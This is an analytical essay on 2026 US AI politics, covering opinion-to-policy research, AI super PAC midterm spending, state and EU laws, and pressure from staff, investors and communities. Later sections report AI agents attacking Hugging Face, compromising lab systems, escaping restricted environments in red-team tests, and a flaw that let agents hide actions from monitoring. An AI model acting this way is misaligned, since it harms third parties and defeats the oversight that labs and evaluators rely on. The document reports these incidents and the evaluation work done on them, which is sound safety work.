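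The sceptic has a stronger case about the details of policy. A poll is reasonable evidence that Americans want more caution, but poor evidence about what share of a company's compute should go to safety, just as people can have a stable view of how much risk to accept from a new medicine without knowing how to design a clinical trial. Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose one overseer, 28 percent picked the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked only about federal officials, most respondents wanted them to play a major role in setting safety standards. Campaigns for federal rules and for state rules could therefore both claim public support.

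## From public opinion to elections and laws

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly and accept closer supervision, but few put this ahead of living costs when they vote. Political scientists have studied for decades how often governments act on opinions like these.

### How often policy follows opinion

For their 1983 paper *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected questions that American pollsters had asked in the same words at different times between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly, then checked whether policy had also changed, up to about a year after the last poll. Policy moved the same way as opinion in 153 cases (43 percent), moved the opposite way in 78 and didn't change in 120. Six were unclear. The finding is usually summarised as policy following opinion 66 percent of the time, which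 counts only the cases in which policy moved.

Policy agreed with opinion more often when the issue was salient and when opinion had changed a lot. Neither condition fits the pace of AI very well. Most voters care more about other issues, and the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was about the same in September 2026 as in February.

Martin Gilens and Page published a more pessimistic study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They took 1,779 policy changes covered by surveys between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the influence of the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and of the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. Going from the lowest to the highest support among people at the 90th percentile raised the estimated chance of adoption by 76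 percentage points, with the other two factors held constant. The same change among people with middle incomes raised it by three points.

The study measures the balance of interest groups as

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, and a group with only a mild position counts as half. If six powerful groups oppose an AI law and nobody supports it, the alignment is −1.95. If two of the six change sides, it is −0.51. By this measure, a split within an industry removes most of its weight, which is relevant to AI because the companies disagree about regulation.

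Critics doubt that the middle class has so little influence. Omar Bashir pointed out that the study's statistical model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the issues. On the 185 issues where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. The critics have a good case that the rich don't simply rule, but they don't refute another of the study's findings, that policy is hard to change. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a new policy, it passed only about 43 percent of the time.

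Wlezien's own model, from his 1995 paper *The Public as Thermostat*, describes how opinion reacts to policy. The public's demand for more of something is

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount people want and P is the amount they think they are getting. He tested it on American opinion about defence and social spending. In the General Social Survey, the share who thought the country spent too little on defence fell from 56 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1985, after a large military build-up.

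For an issue like AI, on which most people agree but few base their vote, the two earlier studies predict slow and partial action, with organised groups deciding most of the details. Under the thermostat model, a government could reduce demand for AI rules by passing a weak law that people notice, but not by passing a strong one that nobody hears about. If AI systems keep getting more capable, P*, the level of regulation the public prefers, could rise faster than the actual level, so that people demand more regulation after every new rule.

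### The money in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which the AI industry spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

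Nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money comes from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), reports that the network received $80.8 million. That total seems to count $5 million twice, because Transformer's *Leading the Future* shows that the lead committee transferred that amount to its Democratic arm in December 2025. Counting the transfer only once, outside donors gave about $76 million.

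The money behind Public First's super PACs is harder to trace. The filings on Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* pages show that the PACs had received about $30 million by the end of September, not counting transfers between them. About $24 million of it came from a sister nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Individual donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, who gave $600,000 across the three committees.

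Scripps News reports that Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put Anthropic's contribution at $20 million at the end of June, so the Scripps figure probably includes a second $20 million gift in July. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go to elections. The nonprofit could meet that condition without changing its spending much, because it had about $40 million from other donors, more than it passed to the super PACs, and could use Anthropic's money to pay for everything else.

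| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to the network | $140 million | $80 million |
| Received by its super PACs, without internal transfers | $76 million | $30 million |
| Spent, according to press reports | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent for or against candidates for Congress, according to filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

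The figures for money raised differ because the networks' totals cover more than their super PACs. At the end of 2025, Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million, which includes affiliated nonprofits, according to the news site NOTUS. The lead committee's report to the FEC for the same period shows $50.3 million. Some of the difference may be money that was pledged but not yet received.

The spending figures for Leading the Future can both be right. The $37.3 million covers only independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, so it leaves out overheads and state races. If the super PACs received $76 million and spent $54 million in total, they would have $22 million left, which fits a WIRED report, relayed by Stan, that the network finished with just over $20 million. Public First's $63 million is its own figure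 and is $37 million more than its filings show. The gap includes $3 million that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Public First sent to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator, but outsiders can't check most of the rest.

Even the filings may not show how the committees use their money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint the watchdog filed with the FEC in May, alleging that both party arms of Leading the Future had paid suppliers through shell companies. The allegation concerns who received the money more than how much the network spent.

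AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. That is a lot for one issue, but only about 2 percent of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* counts in primaries and decided general election races. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Safe seats and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 looks much better than Public First's ten from 17. NDTV Profit, which gives both counts, also notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 30 percent chance. It should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect at all. A fairer score is

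wins added = W − Σpᵢ

where W is the number of winners and pᵢ is the chance that candidate i would have had without the group's help. Nobody observes pᵢ, but independent race ratings from before the spending began would be a reasonable estimate. Sledge used such ratings to show that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Spending in a safe seat can matter because the primary may decide who represents the district. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes a plan to spend $1.5 million on three candidates who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts. But Trump had already endorsed two of them, so their primary wins are weak evidence of the super PAC's influence. One of the two, Aaron Flint of Montana, then lost the general election to a Democrat.

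Flint's defeat was part of a national swing. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. PaidForPolitics' data suggest that the swing had a large effect on which groups backed winners. The main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent $345 million on decided races, but only 3 percent of that money backed winners, compared with 100 percent for its Democratic counterpart. Groups with no particular interest in AI showed the same partisan split. The share spent on winners was 100 percent for a gun control group that supports Democrats and 2 percent for a conservative group founded by the Koch brothers.

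Support for AI safeguards did little to protect Republicans. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan summarises, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Public First spent about $860,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and another $740,000 against a different Republican. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. If the vote there had been a referendum on AI regulation, the result would have contradicted the polls.

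South Carolina's Senate race was Leading the Future's biggest gamble of the general election. The Republican senator, Darline Graham, was Trump's choice in a state he had won by 18 points in 2024. The network backed her in the final weeks through its Republican arm and a new committee called Building the Future. Press reports put its total spending at $4.1 million or $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later copy of the filings has $5.2 million, of which $2.5 million came from the new committee, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. The totals probably differ because the outlets checked at different times.

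Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, says the result proves "being pro-data center can't help you". That position may have hurt Graham, but so may her association with Trump, in a year when Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and Ohio. The network only stepped in once the seat was already in danger, so its money can't have been the original cause of her weakness.

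The national swing therefore explains most of the results in close races, but anger about AI may have contributed to that swing. Researchers could check whether Republicans lost more votes in districts with a proposed data centre than in similar districts without one. They could also compare the results of Republicans who supported the local project with those of Republicans who opposed it.

The advertisements are poor evidence of what voters think of AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the network's plan to discuss the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA",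 Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins after advertisements like these has no mandate to regulate AI lightly.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a candidate in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. As a state legislator, he had co-written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, which matches filings from before Public First's figure rose by almost $2 million.

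Bores lost, even though the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future may still have influenced lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate them into avoiding the subject. If that worked, some lawmakers decided not to introduce bills, and election results wouldn't show it.

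But other lawmakers had reasons not to be intimidated. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress. Leading the Future also lost support because of the Bores race. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again. The $25 million was about three times what the network had spent against Bores.

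Sledge's sources think the networks avoided contested races in the autumn because they had realised how unpopular AI was. According to UA.News, Leading the Future says it was because money has more effect in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates. Both explanations could be true. The network planned in February to spend up to $125 million and finished with more than $20 million unspent. That looks like a retreat, but the plan also depended on donations that never arrived.

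### What the laws actually do

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026.

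New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is now similar, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Judging by OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, Illinois's measure belongs in the same group.

California and New York each dropped a stronger rule before enacting their laws. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. New York's legislature passed the same kind of prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing to amendments that removed it. The public got a law in each state, but companies avoided the rule that could have stopped a release. This is roughly what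 Gilens and Page would predict, although one can't tell from two cases whether the governors were responding to lobbying or thought the original bills were badly designed.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that asks Congress to override them. Leading the Future's sister nonprofit has urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

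On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but would not be fined, because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

Of these measures, only the EU AI Act gives a clear legal power to keep a frontier model off the market. Developers of the most capable general models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also bans some uses, such as social scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, until December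 2027 or August 2028. It also reported that new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material would start in December 2026.

| Measure | Slows development | Redirects it | Requires disclosure | Funds safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not directly | Slightly | Yes | No guaranteed money |
| Federal override of state laws | No | No | Removes state requirements unless it replaces them | No |
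| White House accord | No | Slightly, if companies comply | To an auditor | No |
| EU AI Act | Only if regulators restrict a model | Yes, by banning some uses | Yes | No |

Most of these measures require disclosure, which costs companies little and is easy for politicians to agree on. Disclosure can still change behaviour, since a company that ignores its published safety framework may lose customers or staff. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety, but none of these measures does so. The closest thing to research funding is SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on funding from California's legislature.

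Almost everything in the table happened too early for the 2026 election to have caused it. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm that followed. Longer-standing public concern may have helped, but the evidence is mixed. The Senate's vote of 99 to 1 fits public opinion, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. Their lobbying could have defeated the provision even if the public had never heard of it.

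The accord is the most plausible example of a response to public pressure, since it came weeks after the alarm of September and weeks before the election. By then, however, several of the companies had asked for common rules, and OpenAI had disclosed serious incidents. The agreement requires so little that it could also be an attempt to satisfy the public without much change. In that case Wlezien's thermostat model would mislead, because voters who hear that the problem is under control may demand less regulation before any company has changed what it does.

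### AI companies on both sides

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave to political groups before the midterms, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters. But the total combines money given for opposite purposes. Brockman's gifts helped pay for the attacks on Bores, while Anthropic's helped build the network that defended him.

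Leading the Future outspent Public First by about 1.4 to 1 in federal filings, but Public First was slightly ahead in the press figures for total spending. Neither comparison includes Meta, which planned to spend $65 million on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times. State races are cheaper than federal ones and states write most of the AI laws, so each dollar spent there could have more effect.

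Ordinary lobbying is even harder to divide into two sides. Companies must report to Congress what they spend on lobbyists and which bills they discuss, but not whether they want a bill to pass. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million, and Meta about $26 million. Most of Meta's spending presumably concerned subjects other than AI, such as privacy and children's use of social media. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which shows that developers can lobby for regulation as well as against it.

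A company's support for regulation can still serve its own interests. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would help its business, and in the race models described earlier, a leading company can gain from common rules. That isn't a reason to reject the rules, but it does mean the debate between the two networks covers only part of what the public wants. NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI", and neither campaigns for a general slowdown.

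The groups closer to the majority view have far less money. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 in the bank at mid-year, compared with about $31 million for Leading the Future, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Guardrails Alliance later spent more than $1 million each against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Both lost, but this is weak evidence of the group's influence, as are Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

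The split in the industry probably still helps those who want regulation. If every large AI company had opposed SB 53, legislators would have had to trust outsiders' claims that it was workable. Anthropic's support made it much harder to believe that regulation would destroy the industry.

### After the election

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the first responses to the election were mostly promises. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, predicted many subpoenas for technology executives. Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had helped win her primary in North Carolina, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who received about $1 million in support from the same network, had already introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. These plans would mainly produce more disclosure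 and testing. Voters made some binding rules themselves on election day by rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Some of the candidates Leading the Future backed now favour regulation too. McAdams, who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than AI money on this issue, and these two cases fit his prediction. But journalists are more likely to report cases like these than those of politicians who stay quiet about AI to avoid trouble.

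A federal safety law is still unlikely to pass quickly. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump could veto it. NDTV Profit concludes that blocking a law is much easier than passing one, which favours those who want less regulation.

But Leading the Future's main goal, a national rulebook that overrides state laws, would also have to get through Congress, and the Democrats who now control it owe little to the network. If Congress does nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force. The election may therefore have affected AI policy mainly by making existing rules harder to repeal.

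Congress would find it easier to fund safety research than to create a new regulator, because it has to pass spending bills every year anyway. A committee could add $100 million to CAISI's budget, ten times what Congress set aside for the institute in 2024, without deciding who should regulate AI. None of the promises that NDTV Profit and Miller and colleagues collected after the election included money for safety research.

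## Pressure on AI companies from staff, customers, investors and local communities

Staff, customers, investors and local communities can press AI companies to change without waiting for Congress to act. Staff can withhold their labour, customers their spending, investors their capital, and communities the land and power a company needs for its facilities. Their influence depends on how easily the company can replace what they withhold, and on whether they want slower or safer AI at all.

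### Staff

Skilled researchers are probably the hardest to replace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic earned over $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the year to September 2026. If a senior team left, a rival could hire it within weeks.

The largest joint action by staff, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, made no threats. In the letter, published on July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced forms of automated AI development. A copy of that day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, judging by its September headcount. Almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because they worried about how employers or colleagues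 would react.

But many bosses signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. MINT Research's AI news digest reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expects pacing to be needed "at some point in the future". The letter is therefore better evidence that staff and executives agreed on a request to the government than that staff forced anything on their employers.

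Brendan McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, objected that the letter hid the main disagreement. OpenAI could support it while opposing a federal evaluator with the power to block releases, and Anthropic could support it while proposing that the government have that power. He also argued that pacing gives regulators nothing stable to measure, so they would have to rely on discretion and secret evidence. Brad Carson of Public First replied that the same test would also rule out the Food and Drug Administration's emergency powers. McCord is right that the letter settles very little, but the companies that endorsed it will find it harder to dismiss pacing later.

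Staff seem to have more success with narrower demands. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns that its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both demands concerned a single decision that executives could reverse at once. (Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter about military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.)

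Coxon had signed the July letter as well. He was one of thousands of Anthropic employees, so his resignation in September had its effect almost entirely through publicity. Resigning also harms safety, because the people most likely to object are no longer at the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some of them think the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

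Job applicants can also exert pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants mention safety because it helps them get hired, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Amodei also has a reason to believe that Anthropic's success improves its rivals.

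Employees could lose some of their influence over AI companies as AI does more of the research. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work now and half in a year or two, the company will need the cooperation of fewer people.

### Amodei's appeal to his rivals

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific than the July letter. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said pacing didn't mean halting training.

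Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators, while Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. According to Alberto, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

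The only firm promise Amodei got from a rival was for the cheapest step. Limiting progress would cost companies far more, and competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

Evaluators can still learn a good deal. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks evaluators now get less access than the companies promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

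### Customers

The most clearly measured boycott of an AI company was over a military contract. After OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in late February 2026, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day. How many users this represents depends on the usual removal rate. If one user in 10,000 normally removes the app each day, a 295 percent rise would mean that about four in 10,000 did so. By the end of July, ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, according to a report that MINT Research summarises.

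Business customers pay much more per account, so losing them would hurt more. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a rough test of whether business customers punish unsafe behaviour, since the quarter included both the Hugging Face attack and the alarm of September. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. That was slow growth for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says the company struggled compared with OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack.

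He attributes this mostly to the quality of the models. Many users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, customers that quarter cared more about which model worked best than about which company had lost control of its agents. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations, and some customers objected to how long the company kept data from its Fable model.

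Most customers have good reasons to care about safety failures that affect them directly, such as an agent deleting their files. A bank can demand an audit before it signs a contract. But a customer who avoids a reckless developer must put up with a worse product, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. A company that delays a release also loses business, because customers can easily switch to a rival's newer model. Unless a campaign changes what customers want, their influence probably pushes companies to go faster.

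### Investors

Investors in Anthropic can't easily give it orders, because its founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. They can refuse to provide more money, but the company doesn't need much soon. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion, a record.

Over the longer term, Anthropic depends on growth. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above the total of the agreements that Tom's Hardware lists. Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. It therefore has to keep selling better models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about uncontrolled models that might resort to blackmail, but Mowshowitz reads the same document as making automated AI research central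 to the company's survival.

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. That is a gain of about $90 billion at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's revenue over six weeks at the third-quarter rate would be just under $8 billion. If investors were rewarding safety, they valued it at far more than the delay could plausibly cost.

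Several other explanations are possible. The weekend before, people in the industry had been discussing a rumour that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan notes that the company hadn't confirmed this and that some experts dismissed the claims as overblown, but a rumoured breakthrough could still raise a share price. Postponing a large training run also leaves more chips for customers, and Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. Investors may also have thought that the rules Amodei proposed the same day would protect the leading companies from smaller ones.

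Economists usually separate such news from general market movements by calculating an abnormal return,

AR = R − (a + b · R_m)

where R is the share's return, R_m is the market's return, and a and b describe how the share normally moves with the market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate a and b. They were also very volatile. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. A rise of 7 percent shows that investors didn't panic, but it's weak evidence that they reward caution.

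### Communities near data centres

A data centre developer usually has to get the local government to rezone the land or grant a special permit, often after a public hearing. The electricity company then studies whether the grid can supply the site, and may have to build substations or power lines, which need permits of their own. Residents can oppose the project at any of these stages or go to court afterwards. A state can also impose a moratorium, which stops new approvals while officials write rules.

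Some developers have kept pursuing data centres after local opposition by changing the design or looking for another site. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of concern about water. The developer kept the site outside the city and switched to a design that would use far less water for cooling. In Caledonia, Wisconsin, Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre that October after residents objected, but said it would look for another site in the region.

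Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones in the United States by March 2025. It then counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in about three months. Opposition has spread since. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for a data centre moratorium was going mainstream among House Democrats. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

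These totals exaggerate the effect on AI, because a project's announced value covers many years of spending, and a delayed project may still go ahead. Developers also sometimes propose several sites when they need only one. The largest companies' spending plans are more informative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta hardly changed their combined plans for 2026 during the autumn, and they are likely to spend more in 2027. So far, local opposition seems to have led companies to move and redesign data centres more than it has slowed the industry.

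Local opposition could slow AI companies if enough places refused data centres at once. Suppose companies want to build ten data centres and communities block three. If developers replace two of them at sites that take an extra year, the companies permanently lose only one data centre, but they have less compute than planned for that whole year. A year's delay would matter to an AI company because chips and power are already scarce.

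Less compute would also mean less compute for safety research. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent cut in total compute, using Gan's reference case and assumptions about how research responds to compute.

| How the company absorbs the cut | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 10 percent | 5% slower | 3% slower |
| Customers lose nothing | 10% slower | 5% slower |

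A compute shortage would slow capability research more than safety research, slightly improving the pace of safety research relative to capability research. This assumes that safety researchers can do much of their work without dedicated chips and that the company keeps the same ratio of safety to capability compute. An executive under pressure to finish a model might cut safety research first. University researchers could suffer more than company researchers, since their grants are fixed and scarcity raises the price of renting compute.

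### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped some of their work several times in 2026, mostly after incidents. The table lists the main cases up to early December.

| Start or announcement | Company | Stated reason or preceding event | What stopped | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | Agents had compromised its research systems | A service used for training, and research runs with tools that could reach the internet | Some work resumed in stages under tighter controls |
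| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until August 28 for the largest run |
| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
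| September 20 | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, resumed October 1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared by mid-November |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

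Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, and reinforcement learning is later training that rewards the model for good results.

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says the August measures didn't apply to all research and training, or to customer products. OpenAI moved its research jobs to more secure systems one by one, starting with those for safety and alignment, and expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm.

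As part of the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training, and that it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors.

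The pauses were short for the pace of development, but they weren't trivial. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. A six-week halt to all progress would leave a company's best model with a time horizon about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise have by then. The real effect is smaller because other work continues; Anthropic, for example, can still improve its existing models.

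Other releases continued. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had been updating its Mythos and Fable models in the months before its November announcement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan.

### What public attention added

Public pressure almost certainly didn't cause OpenAI's first pause. The company shut down its training service on July 20, a day before it told the public that its agents were responsible for the attack and eight days before the employees' letter. It had agents loose in its own systems, so it would have needed to act even if nobody outside had found out. Altman said the incident forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for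 safety slowdown* (2026).

The September pause also began before OpenAI disclosed the incident behind it, but by then Coxon had resigned and Amodei had published his essay. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after one research model gained limited internet access, a far smaller incident than an attack on other companies. Public alarm may have made executives more cautious, but so might the newer models' greater hacking ability or the experience of July.

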